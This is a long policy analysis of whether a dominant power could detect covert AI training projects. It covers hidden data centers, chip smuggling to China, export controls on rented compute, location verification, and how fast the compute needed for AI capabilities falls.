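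Government documents can also reveal data centers in closed countries. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), a report by the US nonprofit C4ADS, draws on documents from 2024 and 2025 in China's Xinjiang region and identifies references to American and Taiwanese technology across the region's data center projects. It also describes a subsidiary of the state-owned company China Telecom that runs at least four data centers there, although China Telecom is under US sanctions. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about Chinese sites without visiting them. But nobody seems to have been hiding these data centers, so this is weak evidence about how easily outsiders could find one whose owner kept it out of the records.

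Strider has identified 207 AI data centers that belong to Chinese organisations, 106 of them in operation. In another summary, it says the national network has over 250. The two counts may cover different things or different dates. Even when owners announce their sites, an outsider's list depends on definitions and keeps going out of date.

Financial records could also help reveal hidden data centers. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare these with customs records. Banks already report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In the early 2010s, one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million in proceeds. A bank would probably notice an $8.7 billion chip purchase, but it would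 have much less reason to question one of $8.7 million, which many ordinary companies spend on computers.

A monopolist with influence over the main international banks could see payments that pass through them, but not a government's payments in its own currency to a domestic chip manufacturer. Customs data can reveal a buyer through a sudden rise in GPU imports, but not a buyer that gets its chips domestically. For this reason, many plans rely more on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for the buildings that contain them.

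### Insiders and spies

Even a well-hidden data center needs people to build and run it. Wasil and colleagues list employees, contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers. Their best example of a reward scheme working is a 2016 case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had been misusing up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million.

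Those informants lived under a government that wanted to hear from them, but an employee of a covert state project would be betraying their own government, and no inspector would be there to interview them. A monopolist could offer money and asylum, as intelligence services do now, and hope that somebody found a way to make contact.

The number of people involved matters a great deal. If each of N insiders has the same independent chance p of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

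1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose each insider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending a tip in a given year. With 1,000 insiders, the chance of at least one tip within a year is 63%. With 50 insiders, it is 5%, or 22% over five years. These numbers are illustrative, and a careful government would lower the odds by choosing loyal staff, but a large project is still much harder to keep secret. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs an industrial workforce, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP might need a few dozen people.

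Intelligence services can recruit sources and intercept communications instead of waiting for volunteers. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap and widely available, and fill the world with disinformation and noise. Human sources would then become more valuable, but they might also become harder to recruit, since counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where a foreign officer will meet an agent.

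### Combining weak evidence

Each of these methods has gaps, so Wasil and colleagues recommend using several together, so that one might catch what another misses. A single method is not enough to find small projects. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings that use at least 0.4 megawatts, and one of them contains a covert project. A test that catches 95% of covert projects and wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings would probably flag the real one, along with about 1,000 innocent buildings.

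If investigators then apply a second test of the same quality, about ten falsely flagged buildings remain, and after a third there will probably be none. But all three tests must flag the real site, which lowers the chance of finding it from 95% to 86%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't, because an underground site with its own generator would be harder to find in photographs, infrared images and grid data alike. Evidence from people is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on what the building looks like.

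Such tests work better for the largest runs, because far fewer innocent buildings use 400 megawatts. Investigators could list every building that does and ask what each one is for. The search would be manageable if the monopolist cared only about frontier-scale training, but each time it lowered the size threshold, it would have to check many more ordinary buildings.

### Estimates of the chance of detection

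No one has run a search for hidden data centers, so no one has measured how often one would succeed. The most developed estimates come from Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July. They call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and each tries to make sure that the other is not developing it in secret.

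*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, summarises the group's analysis of covert projects. The two governments would locate about 98.5% of existing chips, finding most in very large data centers and tracing others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and trains the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

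The 98.5% is a share of chips, not the chance of catching a covert project. In the scenario, the hidden chips equal about 500,000 H100s, out of about 200 million worldwide. At 40% utilisation they could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than the largest run in the table above. The group's confidence therefore rests mainly on its view that a project with so little of the world's compute would progress slowly. Its members also think that others would very likely detect a project of that size, but they are less sure of this, and their intuitions about covert projects differed while they were writing the scenario.

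In their summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that owners could declare. This figure also describes where chips are, not how likely the rest are to be found. Both estimates assume that the two countries with the most important chip companies open their records to each other. A monopolist could demand records from its own companies and perhaps those of its allies, but not from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. It would therefore locate a smaller share of the chips in China, the country most likely to challenge it.

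An owner could also spread a run over many small sites that are each hard to find. The run would be slower and less efficient, because the chips have to exchange data over long distances. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander writes that the largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. This is reassuring about frontier runs, but a smaller run could still fall under the MIRI ban, which begins at 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 0.1% of a frontier run if frontier models take around 10²⁷ FLOP.

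The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that superintelligence deterrence has a more basic problem with observability. Some strategists want states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. To time the sabotage correctly, states have to know how close a project is. Buildings, chips and power give some idea of how much compute a rival has, but very little idea of what it has achieved with that compute. An important new training method might leave no trace outside the laboratory.

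The AI Futures Project would answer that compute is the main driver of progress, so a rival with few chips cannot get far ahead even with good ideas. Its analysis depends on that being true, and on a deal under which the authorised projects keep advancing. A monopolist that kept improving its own AI would be in a similar position. If it stopped, for example because it thought further development too dangerous, a slow covert project would have time to catch up.

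A monopolist would also have to find hidden data centers quickly. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that discovering a forbidden run gives no warning if someone has already trained and copied the model. If runs take 100 days, a monopolist that needs six months to confirm a suspicion would usually be too late to stop the training.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

If no search can be certain, someone has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, compares that decision with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspecting suspicious locations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

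Neither number came from a technical calculation. Each government was judging how much risk it could accept and how much it minded foreign inspectors who might also be spies. Suppose instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which sites to visit at random. Three visits would find the test 6% of the time, and seven would find it 14% of the time. Inspectors would have chosen better than at random, but even seven visits could have missed the test, though three would still have been useful. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

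Opponents of a nuclear test ban had a real technical objection. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology, the construction and what other traces it left. Opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and the danger of being caught. Daley expects the same dispute over AI. Governments would have to agree on how large a hidden run they must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon, and an opponent could present any conceivable evasion as proof that the agreement was worthless.

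Daley also describes a vicious circle in which a state limits access because it fears spying, and the other side, left with more doubt, demands more access. Two states can stop at a compromise because each has something to lose if the talks fail. His account assumes this shared interest, and he notes that a leader who expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to join reciprocal monitoring.

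A monopolist would set its own inspection standard. In the nuclear test ban talks, Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections a year, but a monopolist would have no rival to negotiate with. States could still resist, and it would still have to consider the cost. It would also have more to fear from a single mistake than either side did in 1963, because one successful covert project could end its monopoly, while one undetected test would not have ended the other side's nuclear deterrent. If it therefore looked for runs as small as 10²⁴ FLOP, it would be investigating buildings that use as much power as a supermarket.

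## What does chip smuggling show about keeping track of AI chips?

A monopolist that cannot spot small covert projects from outside could instead try to track every AI chip from the factory until it is destroyed, using a registry of where each chip is, who owns it and who uses it. No such worldwide registry exists. The closest real test is the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China, which, unlike a treaty, does not require China's consent.

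### From factory to scrapyard

A registry would start at the fab, which has a count of the working chips it has made. Each chip would get a serial number and, ideally, a secret key stored inside it, so that nobody could pass off one chip as another by copying the number. The server maker would record which chips went into which machine, and the seller would record the buyer. The buyer would sign an end-user certificate, a promise about where the machines will be kept and what they will be used for, and would need permission to move or resell them. Inspectors would compare the chips on site with the record. As in MIRI's draft treaty, they would also have to certify the destruction of worn-out chips.

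Nvidia already makes buyers of its high-end servers certify how and where they will use them and accept in-person inspections, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The original version of the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported chip it covered, according to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation.

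At any moment the books should balance:

missing chips = chips made − chips located − chips in transit − chips destroyed

Checking one site takes little work. If 1% of the chips on its list are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 chips picked at random from the list has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The inspector must be free to choose the sample and the date.

Keeping track of all the world's AI chips is much harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China, equates 660,000 H100s with roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. A registry that located 99.9% of them would still miss 22,000, enough for seven simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each. To leave too few for even one such run, it would have to locate about 99.99%. In practice the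 missing chips would have many different owners, so a monopolist could tolerate a somewhat larger gap, but it couldn't know how many of those chips had ended up together.

### How many chips reached China

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the number of physical chips at about 466,000, because many were B200s, a newer Nvidia model with more than twice the computing power of an H100. Both figures are cumulative and exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

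Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined the results. The first method adds up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts that total, because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived, and then scales it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found about 25% of the diverted compute, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The result depends heavily on this rate. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%.

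The second method starts with vendors inside China, where selling these chips is legal and reporters have been able to count the vendors. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first.

Two earlier estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Epoch AI sets them beside its own, with 90% ranges in brackets:

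| Estimate | Period | Physical chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

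ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI modelled its count of vendors on the CNAS study, so an error in that study could have affected all three estimates.

Grunewald (2026), who co-produced the CNAS estimate, later judged in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The figure is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of one third, since it includes remotely accessed chips and dates from November 2026.

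### Two disputed cases

The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which allegedly passed most of them on to China through brokers. The only amount the indictment specifies as reaching China is $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. The charges, brought in March 2026, have not yet been tested in court. Grunewald reports that a Bangkok firm in this case received servers worth at least about $2.5 billion. They would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with the buyer's electricity supply would have had reason to question it.

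The other case shows how hard it can be to establish how many chips a company has. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. At the US government's request, Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling. In late November 2026 the US government added it to a trade blacklist.

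The dispute also affects the estimates. The 50,000 chips missing from the first audit count as 111,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations, nearly 40% of the total. Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having gone to China, which is one reason its range is so wide.

Nvidia denied for years that smuggling was happening. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion and that the servers were too big to move unnoticed. Taiwanese prosecutors have since charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, with smuggling 74 such servers into China. In December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Gulf News, *Jensen Huang admits chips smuggled abroad amid rising scrutiny over Chinese access*).

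### Renting a chip without moving it

Smuggling makes a registry's records false because the chip is no longer at its recorded location. When a Chinese company rents time on a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays where it is registered and would pass any inspection, even though its user has changed. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. A registry therefore also needs records of which customers log in and who owns them.

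The US rule of 16 November 2026, which extended the export controls to rented computing, is an attempt to create such records. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipments (BIS 2026). Under the rule, a data center that starts renting to restricted companies may need a licence even for chips it already has. If a data center does not give enough information about its customers, the exporter must resolve the doubt before selling to it. Data centers that share their workloads count as one, so a customer gains nothing by splitting its rental among them.

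The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. In the first five countries, buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, these reports list the parties, destination, product, quantity and date. They resemble the first entries in a registry, but they record only deliveries, not what happens to the chips later.

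The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the rule's threshold of about 750 H100s corresponds to only 334 of the newer B200s. A customer that rented just under 750 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which MIRI's proposed ban begins, in about 39 days. The article also notes that the rule's text does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

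The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS now says its 2023 rules already covered some rented computing, including cases where a restricted company uses more than half of a data center's capacity. But BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, and WilmerHale notes that the bill has not become law. Nvidia has said it will comply and has asked Congress to authorise the rule.

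Renting leaves less physical evidence than smuggling, so investigators would like to learn from a finished model what hardware produced it. One person has claimed that a model's published weights show which chips trained it, but the claim is unconfirmed. Even if the claim is correct, the method would work only on models whose developers publish the weights, and only after training is over.

### Checking location from a distance

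A remote location check relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server after t milliseconds can be at most 100 × t kilometres away. A chip in southern Malaysia can reply to a server in Singapore within a millisecond or two, while a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away. The chip must also sign its reply with its secret key, or a different device could reply for it.

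Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can estimate which country a chip is in, but not its address. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, citing Reuters, explains that the software combines a check of the chip's identity with the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. According to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, the identity check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which leaves out the H100. The owner has to install the software, and Wccftech reports that it has no kill switch, so Nvidia cannot use it to disable a chip that stops responding.

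Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, which is probably around 1% of the world's AI compute. Nvidia also plans to continue its inspections after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse.

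Congress may soon require some kind of check. The Chip Security Act, as Rep. Huizenga's office first described it in *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. In March 2026, a House committee voted 42–0 to approve a revised version that allows a year and lets the Commerce Department choose the method, which could be an on-site audit instead of a signal from the chip. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text calls only for "periodic" audits. An owner with advance notice of a visit could arrange what the inspectors see.

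The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors it, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

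Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. Neither bill is law yet.

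### Would a monopolist do better?

Export controls have leaked under weak enforcement, so a monopolist that tried harder could expect fewer leaks. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees check that it follows export law. The Business Times reports that since 2022 Nvidia has spent more on lobbying in Washington, where it pressed for sales to China, than on expanding that team. By the summer of 2025, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own list of blocked customers. Yet shipping records show that over $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed in the following eight months. Someone with the authority and motive to stop these shipments could have done so without new technology.

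A monopolist could do the checks itself instead of leaving them to the seller, put a key in every chip and audit without notice. It could also refuse to sell chips and rent out computing from its own data centers. Smugglers would then have to steal chips from a guarded site, and the monopolist could see who was using each machine. But chips already in private hands would stay there, and the rest of the world would have to depend on the monopolist for its computing.

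Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up only about 3% of the world's compute, even under lax enforcement. But most of the other 97% belonged to owners who had no reason to send it to China. Under a monopoly, many of those owners would be forbidden to build advanced AI, and they would already have the chips.

The American controls also had an easier goal, which was to slow one country down. A China that gets a third of its compute from smugglers, at higher prices and with less certain supply, may still progress more slowly than it would have without the controls. A monopolist fails if one project gets enough chips, so late detection, though tolerable for export controls, is much worse for a monopoly. About ten months passed between the shipments in the Super Micro indictment and the charges, and 2,900 H100s could complete three runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time.

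Stricter rules also make smuggling more profitable. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion worth of AI chips in China between April and July 2025, while the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. A worldwide ban would probably raise that markup and create buyers in many more countries. The monopolist would also need help from other countries' police. Singapore arrested three men over suspect shipments in February 2025, and Taiwan brought its own charges. But both had reasons to cooperate with Washington that they might not have with a monopolist that also excluded them.

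A registry would also miss chips from fabs that don't report to it. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on chips from Huawei, which has no reason to share its production records with the United States.

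## How fast does the computing power needed for advanced AI fall?

A chip registry needs a cut-off, a number of chips too small for the monopolist to worry about. Algorithmic progress, which includes better training data as well as better algorithms, lowers that number every year. If a capability needs C₀ FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs:

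C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If g is 3, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁶ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁶ the year after. Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. To give the same protection, their limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

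The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who used data from 2012 to 2023. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It leaves out gains from post-training, when developers improve the model further, for example by teaching it to reason through a problem before answering.

Most later estimates that include some post-training are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, puts the rate at about 6, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. The paper assumes that a model's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute. It estimates the slope of that line from families of similar models and counts any improvement that compute can't explain as better software.

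MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls after someone has first reached it. This is closer to the problem a monopolist would face, because a covert project would mostly be trying to repeat what others had already done. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The author's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

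These numbers are shaky because few developers publish their training compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a 244-million-fold (5¹²) fall per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* criticises the Epoch AI paper for estimating its slope from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, but its own trend lines often rest on five or six models. One commenter objected that newer models look better partly because developers tune them to the benchmarks, but still forecast that the compute needed for one score would fall about 13-fold over the next year, not far from the author's 20-fold.

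Whitfill's *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that estimates come out too low if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, and too high if they use the least. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published figures and estimates that the compute needed falls about 10-fold a year across all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It notes that this guess might change from one day to the next.

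Some estimates are much lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, argues that since 2018 changes to the core learning algorithm have brought less than a tenfold gain beyond the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. As a check, the post compares GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, with nanochat, a recent program that matches its performance for one six-hundredth of the cost. The post attributes a factor of about six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or about 1.9 a year.

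The newest figure, from October 2026, is also low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. This rate mainly measures the fall in compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, so it is more useful for estimating how many copies a covert project could run than how large a training run it would need.

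### What the fall does to the search

The table shows how long the computing power needed for a capability would take to fall from 10²⁷ FLOP today to each lower level. The last column gives an upper limit on the number of separate projects that the world's stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could support, if it were divided into clusters just large enough for a 100-day run.

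| Compute needed | H100s for 100 days | Years at 3× | Years at 6× | Years at 16× | Years at 60× | Most clusters possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 750 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 7,500 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 75,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 750,000 |

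The real number of sites would be smaller, because large data centers hold most of the chips. But the first tenfold fall cuts the power needed for a run from about 400 megawatts to 40, below the size at which the Federation of American Scientists found satellite images useful. After the second, a run would fit in an ordinary industrial building, and after the third, in a single room. At 29 chips, four standard servers would be enough, and a monopolist would have to check universities and small companies. The world's stock of chips is also growing, which raises every number in the last column.

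At all four rates, a monopolist would eventually have to track clusters of a few hundred chips, but the rate determines how long it has to prepare. At 3×, a frontier-only regime could serve its original purpose for perhaps two years, and the monopolist would have six years to build a system that tracks these smaller clusters. At 60×, it would have less than two years to build one. Since one missed project could end the monopoly, it would have to plan for a rate near the fast end of the estimates.

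In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that if the computing power needed for advanced AI keeps falling, rules based on compute will eventually become unworkable, for example once one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Would progress continue under a ban?

All these rates come from a large, open and well-funded field. A ban would take away most of the money, many of the people and the large computers that outsiders use to test ideas.

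Tadepalli's figures allow a rough calculation of how much a ban on outside research could slow these gains. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and that research effort at the leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. With growth that fast, all past effort adds up to only about 1.2 years of work at the current pace. If a ban cut outside research to a tenth of its present level and held it there, cumulative effort and efficiency would each grow by about 9% in the first year. After ten years, outsiders would have roughly halved the compute they need, a reduction that takes nine months at the current rate of a 2.5-fold efficiency gain each year.

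The calculation is only illustrative, because Tadepalli did not model a ban and his efficiency figure is mostly about running models. It also leaves out experiments, which would be harder without large clusters, so it may understate how effective a ban would be. According to Epoch AI, some innovations look good in small tests but fail in large ones, so a covert group with few chips often could not tell which ideas were worth using.

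Small projects might also gain less from the methods that already exist. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they measured between 2017 and 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help large runs more than small ones. In one comparison, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that estimates which ignore this effect may misstate what better algorithms contribute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the measured progress came from building bigger computers, and progress would slow for anyone who couldn't build them. But their experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they extrapolated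 the results to 10²³.

The compute needed for a given capability may also have a floor, but nobody knows where it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that some kinds of improvement have obvious limits, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. The human brain gives a very rough reference point for the floor. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but highly uncertain guess, then a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10²⁴ in its lifetime, which matches MIRI's threshold for a ban. Training from scratch may need more, because evolution gave the brain a good deal of structure before birth. Even so, a monopolist can't count on the floor being high enough to keep small clusters harmless.

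The case for a slowdown is weakest if AI systems can do AI research. Barnett argues that a model able to automate this research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, with no large training run to detect. A covert project would first need such a model. Tadepalli simulated whether AI-driven algorithmic progress could become self-sustaining with a fixed number of chips and people. It did in 49% of his simulations, though he says this figure is not a probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

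### Open-weight and stolen models

The easiest way for a covert project to get such a model is to copy one. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up around one terabyte, which can be sent over a gigabit connection in a little over two hours. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but it can run on a cluster of only a few.

According to Scher and colleagues, the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b each took 4 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, several times the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a new training run. A covert project could download either model and continue training it, which is presumably why the draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model.

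A copied model can also help train another. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and used about 3% of its training compute. That thirtyfold reduction equals about three years of progress at 3× a year. Distillation mostly helps a project catch up with the model it copies rather than overtake it. The MIRI estimate of 16 to 60 already includes some of these gains.

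Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years. A permanent monopoly would have to last far longer than either gap, and competitors would still have most of their knowledge when a ban began.

Theft becomes harder to rule out over time. Training a model creates copies of its parameters on many chips and in saved checkpoints. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem, so even if an owner erased every copy, nobody else could be sure. He argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would also have to monitor inference on clusters far smaller than those that trained it.

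A monopolist would go on training the most capable models in the world, and a covert project that stole one could avoid the whole training run.

### Does the monopolist's own progress help?

The monopolist would benefit from better algorithms too. If it had a thousand times as much compute as any covert project and equally good methods, it could keep training more capable models even as old capabilities came to require less compute. In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown made a similar argument about leading developers.

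Whether this is enough depends on what the monopolist is trying to prevent. If it only needs to stay ahead, it can let others have capabilities a few generations old, and its compute threshold could stay where it is or even rise. But some capabilities are dangerous even in the hands of someone far behind the leader. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible case in which attack is cheap and defence very difficult. They add that defenders may be too slow even where defence would eventually win. To keep such a capability from everyone else forever, a monopolist has to lower the threshold every year, however far ahead it is.

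### Restricting research

Some proposals therefore aim to slow algorithmic progress. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research that advances general AI capabilities or weakens verification. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for it here. First, steady yearly progress would eventually make home computers sufficient for dangerous AI. Second, a single discovery can bring years of progress at once. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. Third, an entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that chip monitoring would miss it.

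Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services, as they would at declared data centers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett adds that a government would find it hard to recruit leading researchers into a secret program unnoticed. He thinks some restriction on research is probably necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months.

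Barnett also lists ways the restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states that keep inspectors out of military data centers may also keep them out of classified research. Interviews would again lose much of their value if AI systems did the research. Once a method is public, no government can withdraw it, and he rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

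Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to track scientists. Scher and colleagues concede this, but argue that multilateral controls and a narrow scope would limit the danger, and that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence risks a worse concentration of power. Their argument applies poorly to a monopoly, because a monopolist would have no equal partner to restrain it.

A monopolist would also continue the research it forbade to others. Its staff would make discoveries that could leak, and scientists elsewhere would have little reason to accept a rule that reserved their field for someone else.

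## What could be done about the chips and home computers that already exist?

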